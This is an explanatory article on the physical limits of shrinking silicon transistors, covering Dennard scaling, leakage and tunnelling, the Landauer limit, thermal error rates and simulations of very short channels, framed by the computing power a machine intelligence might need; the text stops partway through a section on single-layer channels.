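# Physical limits on shrinking silicon processors, and what they imply for the computing power a machine intelligence needs

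## How a transistor switches, and why making it smaller causes trouble

Silicon processors do their arithmetic with transistors, electrical switches that manufacturers pack by the billion onto a single chip. For about six decades engineers have made chips more powerful largely by making these switches smaller, but physics limits how far that can go. One limit is quantum tunnelling, in which an electron passes through a barrier that it lacks the energy to climb over, provided the barrier is thin enough. Heat sets another limit, because random thermal motion causes errors once the energy used to represent each 0 or 1 becomes very small. Running huge numbers of processors together also means dealing with faulty parts and a heavy demand for electricity.

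The limits on shrinking transistors affect how much computing power a machine intelligence could have. A machine intelligence is a computing system able to do the intellectual work people do. The number of transistors matters especially if such intelligence is emergent, meaning that its abilities arise from many simple units working together without anyone programming each ability. Whether physics rules out any such machine depends on quantities, most of which are determined by how a single transistor behaves.

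### Source, drain, channel and gate

The switch in nearly all digital chips is the metal–oxide–semiconductor field-effect transistor, or MOSFET. A short strip of silicon, the channel, connects two terminals called the source and the drain. A third electrode, the gate, sits over the channel, separated from it by a thin insulating layer. *The future transistors* (Cao, Bu and colleagues, 2023) compares the device to a tap: charge flows from source to drain like water through a pipe, and the gate voltage acts as the knob. The gate has no moving parts and controls the flow through its electric field, which reaches across the insulator into the channel.

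That field changes the height of an energy barrier. In an n-type transistor, electrons carry the current. With no voltage on the gate, the barrier is so high that few electrons from the source can cross it. A positive gate voltage lowers the barrier, and at the threshold voltage a significant current begins to flow. A p-type transistor turns on when the gate voltage goes the other way. CMOS, the standard way of building digital logic, joins the two kinds in complementary pairs, so that in either steady state one of them is off and blocks the path from the power supply to ground. When transistors were large, a CMOS chip therefore drew nearly all its current while switching.

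A transistor never switches off completely, because heat gives some electrons in the source enough energy to cross the barrier meant to block them. The spread in the electrons' energies is set by kT, Boltzmann's constant multiplied by the absolute temperature. At 300 kelvin, a warm room, kT is about 4.1 × 10^-21 joules. The share of electrons with enough energy to clear a barrier falls exponentially as the barrier grows relative to kT. A barrier 10 kT high lets through about one in 22,000. These electrons make up a leakage current, which flows when the transistor is meant to be off.

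### The old scaling rule

Switching a transistor means charging or discharging a small capacitance C, which belongs partly to the transistor and partly to the wires attached to it. The energy this takes is proportional to C times the square of the supply voltage V. If it happens f times a second, the power, in watts (joules per second), follows the relation that Cao and colleagues give:

power ∝ C V² f + V I_off

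The last term is the leakage current I_off multiplied by the voltage, and it drains power whether or not anything switches.

In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out what happens to the first term when everything shrinks together. If every length in the transistor and the voltage are divided by the same factor k, the electric field inside stays the same. Capacitance falls by a factor of k and V² by a factor of k², so each switching event uses 1/k³ as much energy. The transistor also switches k times faster, so its power falls by a factor of k². Its area falls by the same factor, which leaves the power per square millimetre unchanged. With k at about 1.4, a new generation of chips could hold twice as many transistors, run them 40 per cent faster and give off no more heat from the same area.

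Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every 18 to 24 months, depended heavily on Dennard scaling. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) explains that without this scaling, a chip that kept gaining transistors would eventually melt because its heat couldn't be removed fast enough.

Chipmakers followed the rule only loosely. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, 2005) reports that the supply voltage of microprocessors stayed at 5 volts through four generations, from the early 1980s to the mid-1990s. Designers could keep it there because they were moving to CMOS from an older kind of logic that used about ten times as much power. After that, the voltage fell roughly in step with feature size. Power density still rose about thirtyfold, mainly because designers doubled the clock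 frequency with each generation, well above what the faster transistors alone would have given them.

### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor's speed depends on how far the supply voltage exceeds the threshold voltage. To lower the supply voltage without losing speed, designers have to lower the threshold too. This lowers the energy barrier that holds back electrons when the transistor is off, so more of them leak across.

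The exponential above determines how much the gate voltage must change to alter the current below threshold by a factor of ten. Dividing kT by the charge of one electron gives about 26 millivolts at room temperature, and multiplying that by the natural logarithm of ten, 2.3, gives about 60 millivolts. This is the minimum, and it assumes that the gate has perfect control of the barrier. Real gates need somewhat more. Taur, in *CMOS design near the limit of scaling* (2002), took about 80 millivolts as a reasonable design limit. The minimum doesn't depend on the supply voltage or the channel length, so it is still 60 millivolts for a transistor a tenth the size.

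Taur used this to work out how much leakage a whole chip could tolerate. Processors run hot, and at 100°C leakage rises about tenfold for every 0.1 volt taken off the threshold. A chip with 100 million transistors could tolerate an average leakage of a few hundredths of a microampere from each transistor that was off. Across the chip, that comes to a few amperes, or a few watts at 1 volt, before any computing happens. This limit put the lowest workable threshold at about 0.2 volts and the lowest supply voltage for fast logic at about 1 volt.

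As Horowitz and colleagues point out, Dennard had noted in 1974 that kT does not shrink with the transistor. In *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions*, Dennard, Cai and Kumar (2006) reported that fast chips had reached the limit at the "90 nm" generation, with supply voltages of 1 to 1.2 volts. Lowering the supply and threshold voltages again would have raised the total power needed for the same performance. Horowitz and colleagues put the slowdown a generation earlier, at 130 nm, and earlier still for the fastest processors. The accounts are roughly consistent if voltage reductions slowed before they stopped, and the mid-2000s is a fair date for the end of the scaling rule.

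If dimensions keep shrinking at constant voltage and designers use all the extra speed, power density, and with it the heat produced per unit area, rises with the square of the scaling factor. Dennard and colleagues calculated a fourfold increase over two generations.

However, 1 volt is not a fixed limit, because designers choose the threshold. Horowitz and colleagues describe the large leakage of fast chips as intentional. Total power is lowest when leakage is about 30 per cent of the power spent on switching, so a chip with almost no leakage would use more power than it needs to. Designers can also lower the supply voltage further if they accept slower transistors. For a simple circuit of the 90 nm generation, the best threshold was 182 millivolts with a 1-volt supply but 321 millivolts with a 0.55-volt supply. The lower supply and the higher threshold both slow the transistors. Dennard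 and colleagues suggested using lower voltages in chips with many processors, each running at a modest speed. In their model, a chip could hold four times as many processors after two generations, each about 32 per cent faster, with no increase in total power. The model assumed that manufacturers could keep the thresholds of different transistors close to one another, which was already difficult.

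### Tunnelling, and its three routes

Shortening the gate also weakens its control of the barrier, because the source and drain come closer together and their electric fields reach further into the channel. For decades, engineers compensated by thinning the insulator to bring the gate closer to the channel. Taur estimates that the insulator should be no thicker than about a twentieth to a twenty-fifth of the channel length. By that estimate, a channel 25 nanometres (billionths of a metre) long would need an insulator little more than 1 nanometre thick, which is a few layers of atoms.

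Electrons can also leak through the barrier by tunnelling. Scientific American, in an article on the 2025 Nobel Prize in Physics, compared this to throwing a ball at a wall and finding it on the far side with the wall undamaged. The comparison doesn't show how strongly the chance of getting through depends on the wall's thickness, which is what matters most for chips. Quantum mechanics treats an electron as a wave, and inside a barrier the wave fades exponentially rather than vanishing at once. If the barrier is thin enough, some of the wave comes out on the other side, so there is some chance of finding the electron there. A short formula relates that chance to the barrier's width and height. Unlike leakage over the top of the barrier, tunnelling needs no heat, so cooling the chip does not stop it.

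Electrons in a transistor can tunnel by three routes. One is through the gate insulator, between the channel and the gate. Taur estimated that a chip could tolerate a total of about 1 ampere of this current, which meant that the traditional insulator, silicon dioxide, had to be at least 1.0 to 1.5 nanometres thick. Lowering the voltage hardly reduces the current through a layer this thin. In 2006 Dennard and colleagues wrote that thinning of the insulator had ended unless a different material succeeded. Cao and colleagues date Intel's commercial use of such a material to 2007. The new insulators, called "high-k", respond more strongly to an electric field, so a thicker layer gives the gate the same control over the channel.

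Electrons can also tunnel from source to drain, straight through the barrier that the gate controls. This barrier is about as wide as the channel is long, so shortening the gate makes it thinner. The gate can raise the barrier but can't widen it, and neither can a better insulator.

The last leakage route is tunnelling between energy bands. Electrons in silicon can have energies in a lower range, the valence band, which is almost full, or in a higher range, the conduction band, which is almost empty. They cannot have energies in the gap between the two. A strong electric field near the drain can tilt the bands so steeply that the valence band on one side lines up with the conduction band a few nanometres away. Electrons then tunnel across the gap, and current leaks even when the transistor is off. Taur judged this leakage minor in a 25-nanometre design.

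These mechanisms are real, but forecasts based on them have a mixed record. Wong (2002) listed the same tunnelling routes among the most often cited limits, and observed that such lists had led to predictions of an imminent end to progress while transistors kept shrinking. Taur projected that ordinary CMOS at room temperature would reach a channel length of 20 nanometres. Gates are now shorter than that because engineers changed the transistor's materials and shape, first raising the channel into a fin and more recently wrapping the gate all the way round it. A limit worked out for one design may therefore not hold for another. Limits also depend on what the transistor is used for. *Device scaling limits of Si MOSFETs and their application dependencies* (2001) concluded that scaling has many end points, because memory, portable devices and fast processors can each tolerate a different amount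 of leakage.

### What "2 nm" measures

The "2 nm" in a chip's name refers to a generation of manufacturing technology, and no part of the transistor has to be 2 nanometres long. Manufacturers can therefore sell "2 nm" chips even though tunnelling becomes serious at a few nanometres.

Through the 1970s and 1980s, the number in a chip generation's name matched both the gate length and half the spacing between wires, according to IEEE Spectrum's *A Better Way to Measure Progress in Semiconductors*. The two dimensions diverged in the mid-1990s, and chips of the "130 nm" generation had gates of 70 nanometres, shorter than the name implied. Later gates were longer than the name implied. IEEE Spectrum's *Experts Invent a New Way to Track Semiconductor Technology* gives a gate length of 15 nanometres for "7-nanometer" transistors. Chipmakers have also not agreed on how to name their generations,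 according to IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems* (2020), a forecast by industry and university engineers.

The physical dimensions are much larger than the names suggest. The gate pitch, the distance from one gate to the next, has to leave room for the gate, the electrical contact beside it and the insulation between them. Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* puts the pitch at around 48 nanometres for the "2 nm" class, and at 50 nanometres for Intel's competing 18A process. The IEEE roadmap projected that gate length would stop shrinking at around 12 nanometres. The pattern of atoms in a silicon crystal repeats every 0.54 nanometres, so a gate of that length spans about 22 repeats, compared with about four if it were literally 2 nanometres long.

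### From one switch to many

Computing power is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a calculation such as adding or multiplying two numbers that may have a fractional part, and it requires a great many transistors to switch together. Speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s) and efficiency in FLOP per joule (FLOP/J). A chip that draws 1,000 watts and performs 10^15 FLOP/s gets 10^12 operations from each joule, so each operation uses 10^-12 joules, or about 240 million kT. The Landauer limit, the least heat that theory allows for erasing one bit, is about 0.7 kT. The two figures are not directly comparable because an operation involves many bits, but the gap is large enough to need explaining.

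Part of the explanation is that a switch has to hold its state every time despite heat and tunnelling. Another part is that each operation depends on wires and a large number of switches. The remaining questions are how small a switch can be and still be reliable, and how much power a very large number of them would need.

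## What theory says about the smallest reliable switch

Short formulas give the chance that an electron climbs over a transistor's barrier and the chance that it tunnels through. Comparing the two shows roughly how short a gate can be before tunnelling becomes more likely. Thermodynamics and quantum mechanics also limit how little energy a switch can use and how fast it can change state. Better manufacturing can't remove these limits, but each depends on assumptions about what a switch is and how often it may fail, and one much-discussed minimum size depends almost entirely on such an assumption.

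### Tunnelling against thermal leakage

Suppose an electron meets a barrier of width L, whose flat top stands an energy φ above the electron's own energy. The chance that it tunnels through is roughly

T ≈ exp(−2L√(2mφ)/ħ)

Here ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, and m is the effective mass, the mass an electron appears to have as it moves through a crystal. The width is outside the square root, so it affects the result more strongly than the height or the mass does.

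This example uses an effective mass of 0.2 times that of a free electron, close to the lighter of silicon's values, and a barrier of 0.3 electronvolts. (An electronvolt is the energy an electron gains in crossing 1 volt, or about 39 kT at room temperature.) The chance of tunnelling is about 10^-11 for a barrier 10 nanometres wide, 4 × 10^-6 at 5 nanometres and 5 × 10^-4 at 3 nanometres. The chance increases by a factor of about 12 for each nanometre removed.

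The chance of climbing over the same barrier is exp(−φ/kT), or about 9 × 10^-6, whatever the barrier's width. The chances of tunnelling and climbing are equal at a width of 4.6 nanometres. Most of the leakage is thermal in wider barriers and due to tunnelling in narrower ones.

That crossover depends on the barrier height, the temperature and the effective mass. A higher barrier suppresses thermal leakage faster than tunnelling, because only the tunnelling formula takes the square root of φ. With a barrier of 0.6 electronvolts, the crossover is at 6.5 nanometres, although the total leakage is far lower. Cooling the chip to 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, removes nearly all the thermal leakage and moves the crossover to 18 nanometres. A larger effective mass moves the crossover to a shorter length.

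Designers can compensate for a shorter barrier by making it higher, since the chance of tunnelling stays the same as long as the length squared times the height (L²φ) does. A 3-nanometre barrier about 0.7 electronvolts high leaks no more by tunnelling than the 4.6-nanometre one, but a 2-nanometre barrier would have to be 1.6 electronvolts high. That exceeds silicon's band gap of 1.1 electronvolts, so electrons could tunnel between the bands instead.

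Barriers in transistors are rounded humps, thinner near the top, so tunnelling is easier than the flat-topped formula implies. Naveh and Likharev, in *Shrinking limits of silicon MOSFET's*, applied the formula to the calculated shape of the barrier in a transistor with a gate on each side of the channel. With a 12-nanometre channel, the transistor turned off almost ideally. With an 8-nanometre channel, tunnelling exceeded thermal leakage when a strongly negative gate voltage made the barrier high. Even so, with a thick enough insulator, the gate could change the current by a factor of more than 100 million. Tunnelling can therefore be the main leakage in a transistor that still works. The crossover marks where leakage becomes a serious drawback of shortening the gate. Later simulations have gone down to 4 to 6 nanometres.

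### The least heat for erasing a bit

Better barriers can reduce leakage, but some heat comes from the logic itself. In *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process* (1961), the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer explained why, using the example of a particle that can sit in either of two wells separated by a barrier. The left well stands for 0 and the right well for 1. The task is to leave the particle in the right well, wherever it started.

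Someone who knows which side of the barrier the particle is on can put it on the right without losing any energy. A particle already on the right needs nothing done. If it is on the left, a push takes it over the barrier, and a braking force on the far side recovers the energy of the push. But a computer applies the same operation whatever the data. Without friction, the laws of motion work equally well in reverse, so two different starting points can't lead to the same end point, because the reversed motion would then have one starting point and two outcomes. A single operation that works in both cases therefore needs friction, which turns energy into heat.

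The entropy of a system is Boltzmann's constant, k, times the natural logarithm of the number of states it could be in. Erasing a bit reduces two possible states to one, which lowers its entropy by k ln 2. Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least that much entropy, which at temperature T means absorbing at least kT ln 2 of heat. This is the Landauer limit, about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules at 300 kelvin.

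Ordinary logic gates also discard information. Scientific American's *The Fundamental Physical Limits of Computation* (1985), which Landauer wrote with his colleague Charles Bennett, gives the example of an AND gate, whose output is 1 only if both inputs are 1. An output of 0 could come from any of three pairs of inputs. If the inputs are random and the computer doesn't keep them, the gate takes in two bits of information and passes on about 0.8, so it must release at least 0.82 kT of heat.

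The limit applies to random data. Landauer pointed out that a string of bits already known to be 0 could in principle be reset without losing energy, by a procedure designed for that string. The limit also assumes that the erasure always succeeds. *Beating the Landauer's limit by trading energy with uncertainty* (2011) shows that a switch can use less than kT ln 2 if it may sometimes end up in the wrong state. A reset that fails one time in ten removes only about half as much entropy as one that always succeeds, so its minimum energy is 0.37 kT.

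Moving a bit without erasing it need not release kT ln 2 of heat. Lent, Liu and Lu (2006), in *Bennett clocking of quantum-dot cellular automata and the limits to binary logic*, calculated the heat released by circuits made of single molecules, in which the position of charge represents each bit. Passing a bit along a row of molecules released less than kT ln 2. An OR gate, whose output is 1 if either input is 1, released more than kT ln 2 when its inputs differed and the circuit kept no copy of them. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits, would in principle not be subject to this limit.

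Laboratory tests agree with the theory. Markov's *Limits on fundamental limits to computation* dates the first confirmation to 2012, when physicists held a glass bead about 2 micrometres across in a laser trap with two wells and moved it into the same well wherever it had started. The slower they moved it, the less heat this released, and the average heat levelled off at kT ln 2. A 2014 test with a smaller particle gave 0.71 kT, which matches the predicted 0.69 kT within the margin of error.

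Both experiments erased bits far more slowly than a processor does; single erasures in the 2012 test took tens of seconds. They confirm the limit but do not show that a fast transistor could get near it. Landauer himself wrote that his reasoning gave "no guarantee that this minimum is in fact achievable".

### The 1.5-nanometre estimate

Landauer's limit is about energy, but some physicists have used it to derive a minimum size. Zhirnov, Cavin and colleagues (2003), in *Limits to Binary Logic Switch Scaling*, combined it with Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. According to that principle, the uncertainty in a particle's position multiplied by the uncertainty in its momentum can't be much smaller than ħ. A free electron with energy E has momentum √(2mE), which gives a minimum size of

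x ≈ ħ/√(2mE)

With the mass of a free electron and E equal to kT ln 2, x is about 1.5 nanometres. *Fundamental Limits to Moore's Law* (2015) repeats this estimate and adds that such a switch would need at least 0.04 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) to change. It also reports that a surface packed with these switches, all running at full speed, would give off 3.7 million watts per square centimetre, about 600 times as much as the surface of the Sun.

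The size x depends on the energy put into the formula, and kT ln 2 is far too low for a working switch. Heat alone would carry an electron over a barrier of that height half the time, so the switch could not store anything. Zhirnov and colleagues acknowledged that a practical barrier must be much higher. At 100 kT, which is enough for reliable operation, x falls to 0.12 nanometres. That is about half the distance between neighbouring atoms in silicon, so the spacing of the atoms would limit the switch's size long before the uncertainty principle did.

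Lent and colleagues also objected to the derivation. The relation between energy and momentum holds for an electron moving freely, but an electron in a switch sits in designed wells. Narrower wells with a higher barrier between them would work just as well, and in their view the only obstacle is that wells have to be built from atoms. They also pointed to molecules chemists had already made, in which charge moves between two sites only 0.6 nanometres apart. Zhirnov and Cavin (2007), in *Comment on ‘Bennett clocking of quantum-dot cellular automata’*, replied that the momentum in their formula came from kinetic energy alone, and that the result was a simple estimate of when tunnelling becomes significant.

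The tunnelling formula gives an electron about a 14 per cent chance of tunnelling through a barrier of height kT ln 2 and width 1.5 nanometres. So 1.5 nanometres is roughly the width at which a very low barrier stops holding an electron, and Lent and colleagues were right that it is not a general minimum.

A barrier 0.12 nanometres wide would not be workable either, because an electron would still have a 14 per cent chance of tunnelling through it at a height of 100 kT. If a single electron carried the whole bit, a barrier of that height would have to be about 6 nanometres wide for the electron to tunnel through as rarely as it climbed over. The molecular switches avoid this requirement because the charge on neighbouring molecules helps hold each electron in place. Transistors avoid it by using many electrons for each bit.

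### Errors from heat, and the 100 kT rule

In a CMOS circuit, the voltage on a wire represents a bit. A wire and gate with a capacitance of 0.1 femtofarads, charged to 0.7 volts, hold about 440 extra electrons. If a few leak away, the transistor that is switched on replaces them, so a chip can tolerate leakage through a barrier only about 12 kT high, even though it can tolerate almost no errors. Leakage wastes power, but an error occurs only if thermal noise shifts the voltage so far that the next gate gives the wrong output.

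The usual estimate for the chance of an error is exp(−E/kT), where E is the energy of the signal. The E required depends on the number of chances for error. If a fleet of 100,000 chips has 10^11 transistors per chip, each running at 2 gigahertz with one chance to fail per clock cycle, then over the roughly 3.2 × 10^7 seconds in a year it has about 6 × 10^32 chances. For one error a year, exp(−E/kT) must be the inverse of that number, so E must be about 75 kT, or 3.1 × 10^-19 joules.

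Reliability changes very quickly around this value:

| Signal energy | Thermal errors in the whole fleet |
|---|---|
| 50 kT | about 4,000 a second |
| 60 kT | about one every 6 seconds |
| 75 kT | one or two a year |
| 100 kT | one in about 40 billion years |

Adding more processors therefore barely raises the energy each switch needs. A fleet a million times larger would need only another 14 kT per signal to keep the same number of errors a year, so thermal noise does not prevent anyone from building a very large machine.

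The rule that a switch needs about 100 kT comes from calculating the signal energy needed to keep errors acceptably rare. In 2005 DeBenedictis, in *Reversible Logic for Supercomputing*, accepted one error in 10^30 operations and found that the signal energy had to rise about a hundredfold, from the Landauer limit of 0.7 kT to about 70 kT. Frank, in *Reversible Computing*, wrote the requirement as kT ln N, where 1/N is the acceptable chance of error, and rounded it to 100 kT. An energy of 100 kT corresponds to one error in about 10^43 operations, which is stricter than any existing machine requires. The rule is therefore best read as a range of 70 to 100 kT.

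That figure may still be too low, because exp(−E/kT) is a simplification. Landauer distinguished three sources of error in his two-well model. The particle may not have time to settle after a switch, a stored bit may decay while idle, or the particle may end up in the unfavoured well even after settling completely. The formula describes the last source, which Landauer showed is never the largest. To keep errors from incomplete settling as rare as in the fleet above, each switching step would have to last about 75 times the particle's characteristic settling time. Decay matters because a stored bit may have far more than one chance to flip from heat in each clock cycle. With 10^13 chances a second, the barrier would have to be about 84 kT.

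Stein (1977), in *Noise-induced error rate as limiting factor for energy per operation*, calculated the minimum energy from the noise in an idealised gate. In a simple version of such a calculation, thermal noise makes the voltage on a capacitance C fluctuate by about √(kT/C). If the next gate misreads a signal that has moved by half the supply voltage V, the chance of an error is roughly exp(−CV²/8kT). Keeping the fleet to one error a year then requires CV², the energy drawn from the supply to charge the capacitance, to be about 600 kT. By this estimate, ordinary voltage-based logic needs about six times as much energy as the 100 kT figure suggests.

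Some of the energy also goes into charging wires and driving several gates at once, so it never reaches the part of the circuit where it protects the bit. DeBenedictis and Zima account for this in *Millivolt Switches Will Support Better Energy-Reliability Tradeoffs* by multiplying kT in the error formula by a factor. The larger this factor, the more energy the circuit must draw for the same reliability.

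Error correction could in principle lower the energy requirement, but only if checking a result takes less energy than computing it. DeBenedictis and Zima show this with two copies of a circuit and a third circuit that compares their outputs. If each copy gets half the energy, the chance that the same gate fails in both is exp(−E/2kT) squared, or exp(−E/kT), which is the same as for a single gate at full energy, so duplication gains nothing.

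They found a more efficient way to check for errors, which is to represent each number by its remainders after division by several others, such as 199, 233, 194 and 239. Addition, subtraction and multiplication work on each remainder separately, and two extra remainders can correct one error. They estimated that such a circuit could run at about 25 kT with 50 per cent more hardware. A supercomputer performing 10^18 operations a second for three years would otherwise need about 71 kT, so the net energy saving is roughly a factor of two.

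*Physical Fault Tolerance of Nanoelectronics* concludes that, for logic in general, preventing errors is more efficient than correcting them. In circuits made of complementary transistors, the error rate falls exponentially as the number of electrons rises, because each gate restores its signal. Adding error-correcting gates reduces errors more slowly and requires extra wiring. Correction does bring a modest saving in the remainder method, but that method relies on special properties of arithmetic that most logic lacks, so the two results are compatible.

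A reliable signal has to contain this energy, but not all of it has to become heat. In CMOS it all does, because the charge is discarded each time a signal changes. *Power dissipation in spintronic devices* makes a similar distinction for a general two-state switch. Tilting the wells towards the desired state dissipates kT ln(1/p), where p is the chance of an error, while a more complicated sequence of steps can reduce this to kT ln 2. Zhirnov and Cavin doubted that such savings were real, because raising or lowering a barrier means moving charge through wires that have resistance. Lent replied that resistance, like friction in an engine, always causes some loss, but that slower operation can keep reducing it. His reply is physically sound but less useful to designers who need speed.

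Forecasts based on thermal noise have sometimes predicted limits too early. Kish warned in *End of Moore's law* (2002) that noise could abruptly stop progress within six to eight years, because capacitances were shrinking and designers had to keep lowering the supply voltage to limit power. Leakage stopped the voltage from falling before that happened, so signals stayed well above the noise.

### The limit on speed

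Quantum mechanics also limits how fast anything can change. In 1998 Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a system with average energy E above its lowest state can pass through at most 4E/h clearly distinguishable states a second, where h is Planck's constant. When E is 100 kT, the maximum is about 2.5 × 10^15 changes a second. Processors run about a million times slower than that, at a few gigahertz.

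Only the energy that takes part in the computation counts toward the limit, as Frank pointed out in an earlier article, *The Physical Limits of Computing* (2002). If all the mass of a 1-kilogram computer counted as usable energy, by E = mc², the limit would be 5 × 10^50 changes a second, which has no practical meaning. For a switch that uses one electron at 1 electronvolt, the limit is about 10^15 changes a second.

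The bound also applies to reversible computers, because it concerns the energy a system has, not the energy it loses. It is very weak at ordinary speeds. The minimum energy it sets for a switch running at 2 gigahertz is less than a ten-thousandth of kT, whereas protection against thermal errors takes at least 75 kT. Any switch with enough energy to be reliable at room temperature can therefore run hundreds of thousands of times faster than present clocks before this bound matters.

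### Which limit comes first

Heat keeps speeds far below the quantum bound. Zhirnov and colleagues put the practical limit on cooling a flat chip at several hundred watts per square centimetre, and the ultimate limit for liquid flowing over silicon at about 1,000. At that upper limit, a chip whose switches each release 100 kT per change could make about 2.4 × 10^21 changes a second per square centimetre. If every switch changed at 2 gigahertz, the switches would have to be at least about 9 nanometres apart.

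Most transistors in a real chip do not switch in every cycle. If only one in ten did, the minimum spacing that cooling allows would shrink to about 3 nanometres, which is less than the width at which tunnelling overtakes thermal leakage in the example above. For a switch that used only 100 kT, tunnelling could therefore limit density more than cooling does. Present silicon CMOS switches use about 1,000 kT, or 4 × 10^-18 joules, per operation, according to an industry roadmap that DeBenedictis quotes, and long wires add to this. At such energies, designers have to choose between packing switches closely and running them fast, as Zhirnov and colleagues predicted.

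Cooling a chip lowers the Landauer limit in proportion to temperature, but even a perfect refrigerator would use at least as much energy as the colder chip saved. Zhirnov and colleagues found that cooling very small switches raises the total energy per bit, because tunnelling persists at low temperatures.

Tunnelling limits the length of the gate before the spacing of atoms does. The IEEE roadmap expects shrinking to stop at 12-nanometre gates, which are less than three times as long as the 4.6-nanometre crossover, while atomic spacing would become the limit only at far shorter lengths. Thermal errors set a minimum switching energy at least 100 times Landauer's. The 1,000 kT that DeBenedictis quotes is about 13 times the simple 75 kT estimate and less than twice the 600 kT from the voltage calculation, so a transistor's own switching energy has limited room to fall in ordinary logic at room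 temperature. The energy spent on wires may have much more room to fall.

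## Simulations and laboratory tests of very short transistors

The calculation that gave the 4.6-nanometre crossover used one flat-topped barrier and one effective mass. In a working transistor, the barrier changes shape with the voltage on every terminal, and confining electrons to a wire a few nanometres thick changes their effective mass. Physicists therefore simulate whole devices to account for these effects.

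A typical quantum simulation starts with the position of every atom, or a smooth approximation to the crystal, and a guess at the electric potential throughout the device. The program calculates T(E), the chance that an electron with energy E gets from the source to the drain. It then works out where the electrons are, recalculates the potential their charge produces, and repeats the cycle until the potential stops changing. The current follows from a formula that Landauer helped to develop:

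I ∝ ∫ T(E) [f_S(E) − f_D(E)] dE

Here f_S and f_D are the fractions of available states that electrons fill in the source and the drain. Electrons with energies above the top of the barrier produce the thermal leakage and those with energies below it produce the tunnelling current, so the simulation can separate the two.

### The 5-nanometre prediction

Mamaluy and Gao (2015), in the much-cited *The fundamental downscaling limit of field effect transistors*, simulated silicon transistors with gates 6, 5 and 4 nanometres long, each optimised to meet the industry roadmap's targets for fast logic. At about 5 nanometres the switching energy fell below 100 kT, which they took as the minimum that keeps errors caused by heat acceptably rare. Other channel materials and crystal orientations raised the energy only slightly. They concluded that every field-effect transistor at room temperature faces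 this limit, and predicted that the industry would reach it by 2030.

The switching energy is roughly the charge moved times the voltage. An energy of 100 kT is 2.6 electronvolts, so at 0.65 volts a transistor at the limit switches with about four electrons. The channel material affects how fast those electrons move and how easily they tunnel. It has much less effect on how many the gate attracts, which depends mainly on the gate's area and the insulator.

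However, this is the energy of the transistor alone, and in a circuit the signal must also charge the wire to the next gate. Wires on a chip typically have a capacitance of about 0.2 femtofarads per micrometre, so 5 nanometres of wire hold as much charge as the four-electron transistor. A wire 100 nanometres long would raise the signal energy about twentyfold, although not all of that energy protects the bit. Designers can also widen a transistor without lengthening its gate, although this takes up more area. Mamaluy and Gao also left out error correction. Their 5 nanometres is therefore a limit for the smallest possible transistors with almost no wiring, and longer wires or wider transistors would allow shorter gates. The industry is unlikely to test the prediction by 2030, because the IEEE roadmap stops at gates of about 12 nanometres.

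### Where tunnelling takes over in silicon

By the late 2010s some laboratories had reported good transistors with gates under 4 nanometres, which seemed to contradict the tunnelling limit. To test those claims, Markov, Kwok and colleagues simulated silicon nanowires atom by atom, with wraparound gates 3 to 8 nanometres long (*Fundamental Limit to Scaling Si Field-Effect Transistors*, 2019).

At 6 nanometres, tunnelling mattered only slightly, and only at a high drain voltage. The current was about a million times larger when the transistor was on than when it was off, and a 70-millivolt change in gate voltage changed the current tenfold, which was about as good as the silicon transistors of the time. At 3 nanometres, tunnelling made up most of the current. The transistor leaked heavily and switched poorly, even though the gate still controlled the height of the barrier fairly well. Markov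 and colleagues concluded that the devices with reported gates below 6 nanometres actually operated with longer barriers.

A barrier can be longer than its gate because the gate's field also drives electrons out of the nearby ends of the source and drain. These emptied regions lengthen with the square root of the surrounding insulator's permittivity, a measure of how strongly it responds to an electric field. In *Tunneling leakage in ultrashort-channel MOSFETs*, Prentki, Harb and colleagues (2022) used this effect to reduce leakage. They simulated a silicon wire 2 nanometres thick with a 2.3-nanometre channel. With ordinary silicon dioxide, the transistor needed about twice as much gate voltage for a tenfold change in current as it did with high-permittivity (high-k) insulators. The high-k versions came close to the 60-millivolt minimum and could run on less than 0.55 volts.

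Even in those versions, most of the leakage was tunnelling. The wider barrier blocked low-energy electrons, so those that tunnelled had energies near the top of the barrier, where it is easiest to cross. Few electrons have that much energy, and their number falls exponentially as the gate raises the barrier, as it does for thermal leakage. A transistor can therefore switch well even when tunnelling dominates its leakage.

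The 2.3-nanometre result is probably too optimistic for real logic circuits. Prentki and colleagues applied only 50 millivolts to the drain in most of their simulations, whereas a logic circuit applies the full supply voltage, and Markov and colleagues found that tunnelling first became harmful at high drain voltages. The wire was also very thin. Silicon sheets 15 nanometres wide and 5 nanometres thick performed much worse once the channel was shorter than 10 nanometres, mainly because the gate had poor control over such a large cross-section. An earlier study, *Simulations of gated Si nanowires and 3-nm junctionless transistors* (2010), also predicted that a 3.1-nanometre gate could work, but on a wire only about 1 nanometre thick.

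The channel length at which tunnelling starts to matter also depends on the channel material. Chipmakers have considered germanium for p-type transistors because it carries current more easily than silicon, but its smaller effective mass also makes tunnelling easier. In *Source-to-drain Tunneling Analysis in p-type Si and Ge Based NWTs/NSTs* (2023), Hung, Stanojević and colleagues compared the two materials in sheets and wires with channels 5 to 20 nanometres long and 0.8 volts on the drain. Tunnelling began to spoil switching in germanium sheets when the channel was shorter than 17 nanometres, compared with 9 nanometres for silicon. Making the sheets thinner or using wires instead reduced the problem. A germanium sheet of this design would therefore already suffer from tunnelling at 12 nanometres, where the roadmap stops.

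Silicon transistors with a gate length of 12 nanometres also leak current through the insulator between the gate and the drain. *Gate-Drain Leakage Enhanced by Drain-Induced Dielectric Barrier Lowering in Gate-All-Around Field Effect* (2026) compares simulations with measurements on a transistor of this gate length. Tunnelling through the insulator explained the leakage measured at negative gate voltages, which current from source to drain could not explain. The tunnelling increased with the drain voltage.

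### Channels one layer thick

Some crystals form sheets a single layer thick, and a gate can easily control a channel made from one. The most studied is molybdenum disulfide, which also has a larger effective mass than silicon. Kim, Lee and Kim (2026), in *Ab Initio Transfer Length Method Simulations of Tunneling Limits in 2D Semiconductors*, calculated how short such a channel can be before tunnelling dominates. They simulated a single layer between two metal electrodes and varied the distance between them. The electrodes were scandium, silver, gold or palladium, placed either on top of the layer or against its edge.

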